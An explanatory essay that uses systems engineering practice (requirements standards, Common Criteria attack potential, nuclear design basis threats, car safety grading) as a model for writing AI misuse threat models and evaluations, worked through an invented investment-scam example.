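# Systems engineering requirements and verification as a model for AI threat models

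## From a concern to a test: the engineering chain and its AI counterpart

Systems engineering is the discipline of designing, building and running complex products, such as aircraft, railway signalling and hospital equipment, over their whole life. In requirements engineering, the branch that comes before design, engineers find out what people expect of a product and write it down precisely enough for a supplier to build to it and a buyer to check the result. In verification, engineers compare the product with its stated requirements. In validation, they ask whether the requirements, and the product that meets them, serve the people who wanted it.

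AI developers now face a similar task. Before releasing a model, a developer may want to know whether it would help someone commit fraud or break into a computer network. Someone has to turn that concern into a test they can run on the model, with a result that bears on the decision to release it. AI researchers write the concern down as a threat model, which describes who could cause what harm with an AI system and by what route, and they call the test an evaluation.

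### Need, requirement, verification, validation

In an invented example, patients complain that they cannot get across a pedestrian crossing outside a clinic before the traffic starts moving. Once the local council agrees to act, the complaint becomes a stakeholder need: patients reach the far kerb before the cars set off. The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023) defines a need as an "agreed-to expectation" and a requirement as an "agreed-to obligation". So far the council has only the expectation, which either a footbridge or a traffic island would satisfy.

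The council picks a signal. Its engineer measures the road at 12 metres and estimates a slow patient's pace at 0.6 metres a second, which gives a crossing time of 20 seconds. She then writes the requirement: "The signal shall show the green figure for at least 20 seconds after each press of the button." She also sets an acceptance criterion, the result that will count as meeting the requirement: 20 seconds or more on each of ten presses. For verification, a technician times the ten presses with a stopwatch. Each gives 20 seconds, so the signal passes.

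Validation tests the signal at the kerb, with the patients. They need five seconds to notice the green figure and step into the road, which leaves 15 seconds for walking, enough to cover nine metres. The signal meets every requirement the engineer set, but the patients are still three metres from the far kerb when the cars start.

The fault was in the written requirement, and a reviewer could have found it before anyone dug up the pavement. Engineers therefore verify and validate requirements as well as products. Verifying a requirement means checking whether the statement is well formed. Validating it means asking whether a system that met it would be the right system. Kannan and Salado (2025), in *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation*, argue that the usual slogans ("building the system right", "building the right system") blur these cases, because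 engineers can verify or validate a need, a requirement or a finished system, and they learn something different each time.

In the glossary of NASA's *Systems Engineering Handbook*, an expectation may be qualitative, such as "patients get across in time". It becomes a requirement when engineers have analysed it and turned it into a "shall" statement, which NASA wants in quantitative terms. NASA uses "will" for facts and declarations of purpose, and "should" for goals. A requirement doesn't always need a number, though. NASA's own example of checking by inspection is a safety pin that has to carry a red flag with the words "Remove Before Flight", and an inspector can check that by looking. A good "shall" statement seems to be one that two inspectors would judge the same way, and a number is the usual way to achieve that.

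Kannan and Salado distinguish needs from requirements differently, and their distinction matters more for AI. For them, a need is a desired outcome and a requirement is a desired function. An outcome is a state that results when several systems interact, such as the patients, drivers and signal at the crossing. A function is something that one system does, such as showing a green figure for 20 seconds. An engineer can split a function among smaller components but, on their account, can only describe an outcome in more detail. To get from the outcome to the functions, somebody has to decide how the outcome will come about and what each party will contribute, as the council did when it chose a signal over a footbridge. This is a formal theory based on three axioms, and not all working engineers use the words so strictly. In NASA's glossary, for example, a requirement is an "agreed-upon need".

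### The standard and its relatives

The international reference for this work is ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering — Life cycle processes — Requirements engineering* (2018), which engineers call 29148. The International Organization for Standardization, the International Electrotechnical Commission and the engineers' association IEEE publish it jointly. It specifies the processes that lead to requirements, the documents those processes must produce, and what goes into the documents. The first edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE (2011), already covered what makes a good requirement. The second edition came out in November 2018, and a periodic review confirmed it on 19 April 2025.

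ISO/IEC/IEEE does, however, list a third edition that will replace the 2018 text. The comment period for the committee draft, ISO/IEC/IEEE CD 29148, closed on 16 April 2026. The draft's published scope is the same as the 2018 edition's. The 2018 text remains the one to use until the new edition is published.

The most likely reason for reopening a standard so soon after confirming it is that the standards it depends on have changed. 29148 gives detailed guidance for the requirements work in two broader standards. One is ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering — System life cycle processes* (2023), or 15288, which follows a system from business or mission analysis to disposal and has separate processes for stakeholder needs, system requirements, verification and validation. The other, 12207, does the same for software. The 2018 edition of 29148 refers to the 2015 edition of 15288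 and the 2017 edition of 12207. Both now have newer editions, the latest being ISO/IEC/IEEE (2026) 12207. The committee also wrote the 2018 edition of 29148 in response to revisions of these two standards.

INCOSE's guide consists largely of rules for wording individual requirements or sets of them, such as the rule that a requirement should have only one possible interpretation. Its companion volumes include a manual on needs and requirements and a guide to verification and validation. NASA wrote its handbook for its own use in 1995, revised it in 2007, and has since updated it to keep up with the agency's procedural requirements. An engineer on a large project might use 15288 to plan the work, 29148 to organise the requirements and INCOSE's rules to edit them.

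ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 defines a requirement as a statement that translates or expresses a need, together with its constraints and conditions. A note to the definition adds that a requirement always relates to a system, a piece of software, a service or some other item of interest, so there is no requirement without something that has to comply. That note is the most useful line in any of these texts for a comparison with AI.

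### Threat model, risk scenario, capability threshold, evaluation

Large AI developers publish "frontier AI frameworks", documents that set out what they will do as their models grow more capable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the common design. A firm specifies capability levels that call for further assessment or stronger safeguards, then adds safeguards when a model reaches such a level and could enable serious harm without them. Because the Forum is the developers' own association, its reports are good evidence of what the firms intend but much weaker evidence of how well the frameworks work.

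The chain starts with the threat model. The Frontier Model Forum explains that for cyberattacks, companies often write it as a kill chain, the sequence of steps an attacker goes through, and then build evaluations of the abilities those steps require. The Forum also wants regular updates, since attackers find new uses for AI and the same abilities can strengthen the defenders.

A risk scenario is one concrete instance of a threat model, with a stated target, time and circumstances. If the threat model concerns criminals who use AI to extort money from hospitals, a risk scenario might be that one gang locks one hospital's patient records over a holiday weekend. A close equivalent in engineering is the operational scenario, which 29148 defines as an imagined sequence of events in which a product interacts with its users and surroundings.

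The next step is the capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer says a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has written a template for developers who want to follow the European Union's code of practice for AI. In an early version, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it can carry out attacks on its own with the sophistication and scale typical of a nation state's operations, at no more than the cost of hiring human experts. METR (2025) notes in an updated version that the template does not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework.

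The threshold then determines how hard the evaluation tasks must be. In *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*, Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, advises testers to choose which capabilities to measure, decide at what level each becomes dangerous, and then set the difficulty of the tasks based on that level. It recommends tasks around the threshold and easier ones below it, so that testers can track a model's progress towards the threshold.

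*Frontier Capability Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes several kinds of evaluation. A relative assessment compares models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A bottleneck assessment focuses on the abilities that experts think matter most to the harm. A threat simulation tests the model in conditions that resemble the threat scenario, within safe limits, and needs enough trials to produce statistically meaningful results. The more closely a test resembles the scenario, the more testers need to know about the scenario to build the test.

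### Where the two chains part

| Engineering | AI | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder need: an outcome people want | Threat model: an outcome people fear | Well, with the sign reversed |
| Operational scenario | Risk scenario | Closely |
| Requirement: an obligation on a named system | No link of its own | Poorly |
| Condition: the circumstance in which a requirement applies | Capability threshold | Well, but the duty falls on the developer |
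| Verification against an acceptance criterion | Evaluation against a threshold | In part: a high score is the bad result |
| Validation | No link of its own | Test designers take on some of it |

A threat model belongs at the top of the chain, alongside the patients' complaint. Testers start from it, as they do from a requirement, but the note in 29148 rules out treating the two as counterparts. A threat model describes criminals, their victims, the steps between them, and an AI system somewhere along the way, without giving any single system a duty to do anything. In Kannan and Salado's terms, the harm is an outcome that several parties produce together, while a test of the AI model can only examine a function. A developer who tries to test an AI model directly against a threat model is like a technician who tries to test "patients get across in time" with a stopwatch.

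The AI chain still has a requirement, most of which is in the promise attached to the threshold that if the model reaches this level, the developer shall add those safeguards. NASA separates product requirements, which have the form "the product shall", from personnel requirements, which begin with a responsible party, and the promise is a personnel requirement. An evaluation shows whether the promise has come into force, so a model cannot "pass" it in the way the signal passed. Once the safeguards exist, they can have product requirements ("the released system shall refuse the following requests"), which can be verified in the ordinary way.

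Some sample wording from METR for developers behind the frontier comes closer to a requirement on the model itself. It allows a firm to treat its model as safe to develop and deploy, at least with respect to catastrophic risk, if the model scores substantially lower than the leading models of early 2024, and lower than human experts, on cheap benchmarks for the capabilities of concern. The model must also have had no special training on chemical or biological data. A reviewer could check a model against most of these conditions. But the wording doesn't specify how much worse than an expert a model must be for the harm to be unlikely, and only a link to a threat model could settle that.

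Engineers call such recorded links traceability, and they want to follow them in both directions, from each need down to its tests and from each test up to its need. AI developers find the upward direction hard. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* (2025) offers a method for turning test scores into capability levels, but leaves mapping those levels to specific threat models and risk thresholds for future work. This is only one firm's method, but an engineer would call any test without that link an orphan, however accurate its measurements.

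Kannan and Salado give another reason for care. In their theory, whether meeting the requirements is enough to satisfy a need depends on the path chosen for satisfying it, and evidence that suffices for one path may be irrelevant to another. The council chose the path that it then built, but with a threat model, the person who intends harm chooses the path. Even if a developer shows that a model gives no help along the path the threat model describes, a criminal can take a different one.

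This makes the right amount of detail hard to judge. If a threat model has too little, two teams can build unrelated tests from it. If it has too much, the test result may apply only to a particular gang, hospital and weekend. INCOSE asks that the detail in a statement suit the level of the thing it describes, which is sensible but doesn't specify how much detail is enough. For AI, the question applies to each link in the chain. How much must a threat model contain before someone can write a fair scenario from it, and how much must the scenario and the threshold contain before someone can build an evaluation?

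Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a finished model, and someone at the review meeting objects that "AI will make investment scams easy for anyone." The worry is reasonable, and if it is true of this model, it ought to affect the decision. But by NASA's convention, a "will" sentence is a claim about the future, so the objection places no obligation on the model or the developer.

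## Describing the threat: what engineers who test against attackers and hazards write down

The claim that AI will make investment scams easy for anyone is too vague to be much use to a tester. "Anyone" could be a teenager with a phone or a retired stockbroker with a list of old clients, and the stockbroker would need far less help from an AI model. Engineers in other fields face the same problem when they test a product against an attack or accident they can't stage for real, so they first write a description of the attacker or accident and use it to decide how to run the test. Computer security, nuclear security and car safety each have a settled form for that description.

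### Computer security: scoring the attacker

Laboratories that check the security of products such as operating systems and smartcards work to an international standard, Common Criteria (2022), also published as ISO/IEC 15408. The maker of the product starts by describing the security problem. Each threat consists of a threat agent, an asset (something of value), and an adverse action by the agent against the asset. The agent can be a person, a group, a computer process or an accident, and the description can also include the agent's expertise, resources, opportunity and motivation. In one of the standard's examples, a paid hacker with substantial expertise and standard equipment copies confidential files from a company's network.

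The author then writes security objectives, which are short statements of what the product or its surroundings must achieve, and traces them to the threats. The standard's example is a threat, T17, in which an agent reads confidential information on its way from A to B, and an objective, OT12, under which the product keeps that information confidential. Every threat needs at least one objective, and an objective that traces to nothing is not allowed. The author must also argue that meeting the objectives would counter the threat. Countering can mean making an attack harder or less likely to succeed, so the objectives don't have to eliminate the threat.

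A companion volume, Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), gives evaluators a way to score how much an attack demands of the attacker. They score five factors and add them up to get a total called the attack potential.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find the weakness and mount the attack | 0 for a day or less; 1 for up to a week; 2 for up to a fortnight; 4 for up to a month; 3 more for each extra month up to the fourth (13); 2 more for each of the next two (17); 19 for anything longer |
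| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke 9 |

The table's terms have definitions. Restricted knowledge, for example, is information that the maker shares under a non-disclosure agreement, while only a few individuals hold critical knowledge. Access is easy if the attacker needs the product for less than a day and uses fewer than ten samples of it. It is difficult if the attacker needs a month or a hundred samples. When an attacker can't get enough access, evaluators treat the attack as impossible in that setting. For instance, an attack that takes two weeks to recover a key is no use against an owner who changes the key every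 week.

In an invented example, a laboratory opens an electronic door lock without the key. The attack took three weeks (4 points) and needed an expert (6), documents under a non-disclosure agreement (3), two weeks with the lock (4) and specialised equipment for measuring its power consumption (4). The total is 21. Attacks of up to 9 points need only Basic attack potential, 10 to 13 points Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more beyond High. The lock therefore fails if its maker claimed that it resists attackers of High potential, but passes with the same flaw if the maker claimed only Moderate.

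The stated strength of the attacker also determines how thoroughly evaluators search for flaws. At the lowest levels they rely on public lists of known flaws, and from Enhanced-Basic upwards they are also expected to read conference papers and university theses. The Swedish certification body explains in FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment* that an evaluation against Basic attackers would not consider attacks that require Moderate potential or more. When the stated attacker is weak, evaluators therefore search less, and their report will list fewer flaws for that reason alone.

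The score can fall sharply without any change to the product. Common Criteria notes that people sometimes write attack tools and give them away, so that users with little expertise can run them. If someone posted a script that opened the invented lock, a layman could open it in an afternoon with public information, standard equipment and brief access, and the score would fall from 21 to 1. An AI model that wrote the script on request would lower the score by the same amount, so attack potential is a promising way to express how much help a model gives.

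Attack potential is a rough measure. The methodology states that the values are "not mathematically proven" and lets the authorities who oversee evaluations adjust them. It treats motivation as part of attack potential but gives it no points, because an attacker's motives are hard to translate into a probability of attack except at the extremes. Some industries have altered the table for their own products. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, counts access to samples as a factor separate from the window of opportunity. For smartcards, according to slides from the industry body GlobalPlatform (2026), evaluators give separate scores for finding an attack and for repeating it. An AI developer worried about novices would want the same split, since a novice will usually be repeating what someone else, or a model,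 has worked out.

### Nuclear security: one adversary for every plant

Lock makers can each choose which attackers to design against, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes that choice for American nuclear power stations. Its design basis threats describe the adversaries that a plant's guards, barriers and alarms must be able to stop. According to the NRC, they have been in its regulations since 1979, and it revises them when the threat changes.

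The public description of the threat that nuclear plants must prepare for is in section 73.1 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Purpose and scope*. In the sabotage case, the attackers are well trained, have military skills, and are willing to kill or be killed. They know enough to find the equipment they want to destroy. An insider may help them by opening doors and disabling alarms, or only by passing on information. They carry automatic weapons with silencers, explosives and incapacitating agents, and they can use vehicles on land or water. They may arrive as a single group at one entrance, as several groups, or as individuals at separate entrances. Plants must also prepare for an internal threat, vehicle bombs on land and water, and a cyber attack. The adversary for theft of nuclear material is almost identical.

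The regulation doesn't give the number of attackers or the size of the bomb. The NRC (2005) explained that such details are in separate "adversary characteristics documents", which contain classified information and are not public. The regulation's general description is enough to understand the duty to defend against these adversaries "with high assurance", but anyone who has to build a fence or stage a mock attack needs the separate documents.

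The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends a similar procedure to its member states. The state assesses the threat with help from its intelligence and police services, and the responsible authority turns the assessment into a design basis threat.

The NRC tests plants against this adversary with mock attacks, which it calls force-on-force exercises. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* (2024), inspectors visit each site every three years and use table-top drills, earlier reports and the plant's security plan to design commando-style attacks on its weak points. NRC staff describe a week of on-site planning that ends with the inspectors giving the scenarios to a mock adversary force. In AI terms, the design basis threat is the threat model and each exercise is a risk scenario. Inspectors write new scenarios for every visit, but the adversary stays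 the same from plant to plant. The staff also reported that inspectors were still finding deficiencies after several rounds of exercises. That could mean new scenarios keep exposing old weaknesses, or plants let their defences slip between visits.

Testing against a written adversary also requires suitable people to play it. Before September 2001, the mock attackers often included security officers from the plant or other plants, or members of state police tactical teams, and the NRC found that this mixture caused inconsistencies. The programme now uses a force trained to NRC standards for fitness, tactics and firearms, and the NRC requires a clear separation between that force and the plant's guards. An AI developer who recruits "novices" for a trial has the same problem, because two groups of novices can differ widely in ability.

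On 3 April 2026 the commissioners approved a plan under which plant operators will lead the exercises by 2028 while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The NRC will still pick the target and, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), will keep the power to review and approve scenarios. But it will stop rating the results "effective", "ineffective" or "indeterminate". An NRC official, Jeremy Groom, told Nuclear News that operators know their sites better and will make the scenarios more realistic, and that without these ratings both sides will concentrate on learning. Both arguments are reasonable, but the operator will have a say in how its own plant is attacked, and outsiders will find it harder to tell how the plant did.

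### Car safety: a hazard and a place

Car engineers mostly describe failures that involve no attacker. Under ISO 26262, their standard for electrical and electronic systems, they start from a malfunction, such as power steering that turns the wheels by itself, and combine it with an operating situation. This malfunction might dent a bumper in a car park at walking pace, but it could kill someone on a motorway. Each combination of hazard and situation is called a hazardous event, and engineers analyse each one separately.

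They rate every event for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E0 to E4, how often the car is in that situation) and controllability (C0 to C3, how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm). A table in the standard converts the ratings into a grade from A to D, with D the most demanding, or into no grade. With invented but plausible ratings, the motorway event (S3, E4, C3) gets a D and the car park event (S1, E3, C1) gets no grade. The engineers then write a safety goal, such as "The steering system shall not turn the wheels without a command from the driver." The goal takes the highest grade of any event it covers, and the grade determines how strict the later design and testing must be.

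ISO 26262 also warns against excessive detail. If an engineer replaces "driving on a motorway" with "driving in the outside lane of a motorway, at night, in heavy rain", exposure might drop from E4 to E2, because cars spend much less time in that situation. The grade would then drop from D to B, even though the steering would be just as dangerous as before. Engineers must therefore avoid dividing situations so finely that the grade drops. A risk scenario about one gang, one hospital and one holiday weekend can likewise make a common danger look like a rare coincidence.

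Engineers also rate each hazard as if the system's own safety mechanisms were absent, so that a planned safeguard can't lower the initial rating.

### The fields side by side

| Field | Common Criteria | Design basis threat | ISO 26262 | Test choice that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Threat agent | Outside force, insider or both | None; the car malfunctions | Who plays the attacker |
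| Skill | Layman to several experts | Military training | Drivers' ability to react | Whom to recruit |
| Prior knowledge | Public to critical | Enough to find key equipment; insider help | None | What to tell the attackers first |
| Equipment | Standard to bespoke | Weapons, explosives, vehicles | None | Which tools to allow |
| Time and access | Both scored | Absent from the public text | None | How long to run the test |
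| Target | Asset | Plant or nuclear material | People in and around the car | Whom or what to attack |
| Harmful act | Adverse action | Sabotage or theft | Malfunction | What counts as success |
| Situation | Assumptions about surroundings | The site, different each time | Operating situation | Which defences to include |
| Size of harm | Value of the asset, not scored | Implied by the act | Severity | How strict to be |

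If the skill field is blank, one laboratory can recruit computing students and another pensioners, and both can claim to have tested novices. If the prior knowledge field is blank, testers don't know whether to give participants a manual. A blank time field is easier to overlook because every test ends at some point. Participants who fail after an afternoon might have succeeded in a month, and if the report doesn't explain why the test lasted an afternoon, readers can't tell whether they failed for lack of time.

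Common Criteria states its limits most openly in the situation field. Authors may assume, for example, that users won't write down their passwords, and evaluators accept such assumptions without testing them. The situation around a scam also includes defences, such as banks that delay suspicious payments and relatives who ask questions. A tester can include those defences or assume they are absent, but has to know which choice the test makes.

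The size of the harm helps a developer decide which threat models need the most testing and how strict the tests should be. An AI threat model also needs a field for which version of the model the attacker is assumed to have access to and whether its safeguards are on.

### What AI guidance asks for

AI guidance usually covers the actor and the harmful act. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in its draft guidance on managing misuse risk for dual-use foundation models, asks developers for threat profiles that connect a kind of actor with the harmful task it might attempt. The Frontier Model Forum's kill chains break the act into steps. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach, which covers the system's capabilities, what the threat actor does with them and what kinds of actor might be involved.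 The aim is to describe realistically the most plausible pathways to harm and the expected damage.

Their list of questions is short and open-ended, so a developer could add to it. But it leaves out the attacker's time, money, prior knowledge and access to the target, as well as the target's existing defences. Some of this information appears later in the chain. METR's sample cyber threshold, for example, includes a cost limit equal to the price of hiring human experts, which a tester who reads only the threat model would miss.

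The gap matters when a developer tests its safeguards. Shah and colleagues recognise that a criminal might put in much more effort than the developer's red team (testers who play the attacker), so they give the team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or looser settings. In Common Criteria terms, they are using knowledge to make up for a shortage of time. That scale gives 11 points for critical knowledge of a product and 10 for three months' work. The scale is crude and wasn't designed for AI, but a reader could use it to consider whether the advantage was large enough, provided the developer states how much time the real attacker is assumed to have.

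*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), by Gekker, Segal and colleagues at Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, shows most fully how one field in a threat description affects the tests. In its example, a decision maker wants to know whether an AI system could help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. Before anyone writes a test, the evaluators ask whether the developers work for the target, and the decision maker chooses insiders. Finding information about the target from outside then stops mattering, because insiders already know it. The ability to measure becomes moving from one computer to another inside the network, and the danger level becomes doing so without alerting standard security software. Deriving the abilities from the scenario takes further steps, but most of the difference comes from specifying that the developers are insiders.

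They also limit the place and the period. If the decision maker's region has no nuclear plants, a scenario about one is out of scope. Anything beyond the next year is also out of scope. Of the AI guidance discussed here, theirs comes closest to giving the situation its own field. They offer the procedure as practitioners' advice and leave experimental checks of it for future work.

### Who decides on the attacker

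Of these fields, only nuclear security clearly has an official reference adversary, so AI is not unusual in lacking one. A regulator uses classified information to define the adversary, and the same definition applies to every plant. In Common Criteria, the standard does not cover how threats are derived. The product's maker writes them down and evaluators take them as given, although a note warns that the value of an evaluation depends strongly on how well the author described the problem. Car manufacturers also rate their own hazards.

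Makers of locks and cars do have a common scale and somebody who checks its use. "Proficient" means the same thing from one laboratory to another, and a certification body can reject a laboratory's verdict. No public body appears to have published a reference adversary or a similar scale for AI misuse. Each developer writes its own threat models, so a "novice" may have a science degree in one company's framework and no degree in another's. Shared definitions for the fields in a threat model would be a smaller step than an official adversary, and the example of Common Criteria suggests that they could provide much of the benefit.

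An official adversary would still have one clear advantage, because a developer couldn't make its model look safer by choosing a weak attacker. But the regulator would have to keep it up to date. When the NRC (2026) proposed a rewrite of its security rules in June, its chairman complained that the existing rules had reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". The proposal, NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), would replace many prescriptive rules with performance-based ones. Secrecy is another drawback, since outsiders can't judge a test against an adversary whose details they can't read. That seems less of a problem for fraud than for nuclear sabotage, because police forces and banks see many real cases and could describe a typical fraudster without revealing much.

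A deeper difference is what the engineers test. Engineers test whether a lock or a power station withstands an attack. In a scam, the attacker uses the AI model against someone else, so the developer tests how much the model reduces what the attacker needs. When the developer tests its own safeguards, the model is the target, as the lock is, because a user is attacking it. A threat model should make clear which of these attacks it describes, and it should record the skill needed to fool a chatbot separately from the skill needed to fool a pensioner.

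### The scam, filled in

The developer at the review meeting can now replace "anyone" with a set of entries. All of them are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | One adult working alone |
| Skill | No experience of fraud, sales or finance; writes fluently, can't program |
| Prior knowledge | Public information only; no stolen customer lists |
| Equipment | A phone, a laptop and £500 |
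| Time and access | Four weeks of evenings; contact with victims through a messaging app |
| Target | People over 60 with savings who have replied to an online advertisement |
| Harmful act | Persuading them by text message to pay into a fake investment |
| Situation | The victim's bank shows its usual fraud warning before the payment |
| Size of harm | £5,000 from each of ten victims |
| Model access | The paid public version, with safeguards on |

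The entries are specific enough for two teams to recruit similar participants and give them similar materials. They leave out the victim's name, the month and the brand of the fake investment, because those details would make the scam look rarer without changing the test. Different entries would change the test a great deal. For example, if the scammer had a stolen customer list, they wouldn't need to find victims, and the testers could leave out that step.

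The Common Criteria points can be applied to this case, as an illustration only. Without the model, the scam might take a proficient person (3) two months (7), with public information, moderate access to the victims (4) and standard equipment, for a total of 14. With the model, it might take a layman four weeks (4), with the other factors unchanged, for a total of 8. The rating drops from Moderate to Basic, but the drop alone doesn't show that the model helps people with no experience, which was the objector's specific concern. A month's extra work can count for as much as proficiency, so the total could fall just as far if the model only saved time for practised fraudsters. The developer should therefore keep the fields separate and hold skill at "layman" while the others vary.

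## Writing a statement that can be checked

The developer now has a table that describes the scammer, but someone still has to write a statement that a test can confirm or refute.

### The parts of the sentence

Most requirements follow a fixed order, which Glinz's lecture slides *Requirements Engineering I* (2019) give as condition, subject, action, object and restriction. In his turnstile example, when the system senses a valid card, it shall send the turnstile an unlocking command within 100 milliseconds. The requirement for the council's crossing follows the same order: "When a pedestrian presses the button (condition), the signal (subject) shall show (action) the green figure (object) for at least 20 seconds (restriction)." Many engineers call the restriction the constraint.

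ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 defines a condition as a measurable attribute, in words or numbers, that marks the circumstance or event in which a requirement applies. Glinz makes the condition optional because some requirements apply all the time. A statement of AI harm almost always needs one. "The model can deceive savers" could describe an expert using a model with no safeguards or a beginner using the public version, which are very different claims.

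It is easy to give a requirement the wrong subject. *Writing Good Requirements* (Hooks, 1993) calls this the "subject trap" and gives an example from spacecraft specifications. An engineer writes that the guidance and control subsystem shall hold the craft's attitude to within 0.2 degrees, but the propulsion subsystem has to help. The requirement belongs to the whole system, and assigning it to one part causes errors in everything engineers derive from it. The statement "the model shall not defraud savers" has the same fault, because a model can't defraud anyone alone.

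Passive sentences can leave out who acts. "Safeguards shall be added if fraud is found" omits both who looks for fraud and who adds the safeguards. INCOSE and NASA both tell authors to use the active voice for this reason.

### Nine characteristics

ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 and INCOSE list the same nine characteristics for judging a single requirement. INCOSE includes five of them (necessary, appropriate, singular, correct, conforming) because each requirement is written from a need or another source. It includes the other four (unambiguous, complete, feasible, verifiable) because two parties must reach a fair agreement on the requirement. The objection from the review meeting falls short on most of the nine.

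| Characteristic | What a reviewer asks | "AI will make investment scams easy for anyone" |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Does a need or a higher requirement call for it? | Yes: people lose their savings to scams |
| Appropriate | Does the detail suit the level? | For a worry, yes; for a test, no |
| Unambiguous | Would all its readers take it the same way? | No: "easy", "anyone" |
| Complete | Does it give the conditions and limits? | No |
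| Singular | Does it state one thing? | Yes |
| Feasible | Can someone achieve it within cost, time and law? | Nobody has to achieve anything |
| Verifiable | Can someone check it and satisfy the approver? | No |
| Correct | Does it represent its source accurately? | Partly: the objector meant this model, not all AI |
| Conforming | Does it follow the agreed pattern? | No: it says "will" and gives nobody a duty |

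Whether a statement is verifiable depends partly on who approves the result. Under INCOSE's definition, the wording must allow someone to verify the result "to the approving authority's satisfaction". At the crossing, that authority is the council officer who signs for the signal, and for a lock it is the certification body. For most AI thresholds, the developer writes the statement, runs the test and approves the result, so vague wording causes it few problems. A developer that wanted to be held to its thresholds would have to name someone else as the approving authority.

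Hooks suggests making a sentence verifiable by deciding, while writing it, how to check it and what result to accept. Her four methods of checking are examination, analysis, test and demonstration. Anyone who tries this with the objection about scams immediately has trouble answering those two questions, and discovering the problem at a desk costs far less than discovering it halfway through a trial with paid participants.

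"Appropriate" concerns the amount of detail, and Hooks gives an example that AI developers could use. NASA once planned an emergency vehicle to bring crews home from a space station. An engineer submitted a requirement about the state of the sea in which it would land, although nobody had required a landing at sea. He had been working on a design that came down in water, and he knew from the Apollo missions that rescuers could reach a crew only in certain seas. When asked why the requirement was needed, he explained that the crew couldn't stay inside for long. His real requirement was to get them out within a set time of landing, wherever the vehicle came down.

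The sea state was a valid detail at the wrong level. In Hooks's account, the requirements at each level state what is needed and leave how to achieve it to the level below, where that "how" becomes the new "what". For AI, a threat model should name the actor and the harm, a risk scenario should specify the route, and a test should specify the exact messages. The right amount of detail for "a statement of harm" therefore depends on its level. Asking "why?" about a detail usually shows which level it belongs to, as it did with the sea state.

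### Rules for wording a harm

INCOSE turns the nine characteristics into 42 rules. Many are minor, such as the rule on consistent decimals, but eight matter for statements of harm. The examples in this table are invented.

| Rule | Faulty statement | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| No vague terms | "gives significant help with fraud" | "at least doubles the number of victims who pay" |
| No escape clauses | "The developer shall test for fraud where appropriate" | "The developer shall test for fraud before each release" |
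| Explicit conditions | "can deceive savers" | "can deceive savers when its safeguards are on" |
| Range of values | "victims lose £5,000" | "each victim loses £1,000 to £10,000" |
| Measurable performance | "writes convincing messages" | "writes messages that at least 5 of 20 readers answer" |
| No built-in solution | "clones the voices of relatives" | "impersonates relatives" |
| Avoid "not" | "shall not assist fraud" | "shall refuse each request on the fraud list" |
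| Avoid absolutes | "shall always refuse" | "shall refuse at least 98 requests in 100" |

INCOSE's list of vague words to avoid in requirements includes "significant", "sufficient", "effective", "reasonable" and "any". *How to Write a Good Requirement*, a checklist in NASA's handbook, adds "easy", "safe" and "robust", along with words that end in "-ly" or "-ize". Together the lists exclude many of the adjectives people use to describe their worries.

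The advice to avoid "not" exists because negative statements are hard to check. A technician can confirm that a signal shows green for 20 seconds by timing it. To confirm that a model does not assist fraud, a tester would have to try every request that anyone might type, which would never end. But people who work on safety can hardly avoid negative statements, such as the car engineers' safety goal about steering without a command. The usual solution is to require a positive action on a finite list, as in the table. That can be checked in an afternoon, but it doesn't cover requests that aren't on the list.

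The rule against naming a solution in a requirement matters for crime because a scammer can switch methods. Testers who look only for cloned voices may miss a model that writes very convincing scam letters. INCOSE does allow an author to name the solution when there is a reason to restrict the design. For an AI threat model, the equivalent reason would be evidence that fraudsters prefer the named method.

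Numbers can also be too precise. NASA suggests asking what the worst outcome would be if a tolerance were doubled or tripled. If the developer would make the same decision whether a model persuaded 10 or 20 victims in 100, the exact figure is unnecessary.

### If, then

*EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)*, a 2009 paper from Rolls-Royce by Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues, offers a small set of templates from the aircraft industry that suit unwelcome events particularly well. It sorts requirements into five types. One type is always active, and the others begin with "when" for an event, "while" for a state, "where" for an optional feature, and "if ... then" for what the paper calls unwanted behaviour. In one example, if a pilot commands reverse thrust in flight, then the control system shall keep the thrust reversers from deploying.

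"Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax" gives unwanted behaviour its own template because, it reports, such behaviour is a major source of omissions in early requirements, and leaving it out leads to expensive rework. The term covers failures, disturbances and users who don't behave as the designers hoped. A footnote links it to "misuse cases", which describe hostile users whose goals conflict with everyone else's. Someone using a chatbot to run a scam is a clear example.

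An AI developer's promise to add safeguards at a threshold has the same form. Under the EARS rules, the response is required if and only if the condition after the "if" is true. In the developer's promise, that condition is the statement of harm. If the statement is vague, outsiders can't tell whether the developer has to add the safeguards yet, even if the safeguards are described in detail.

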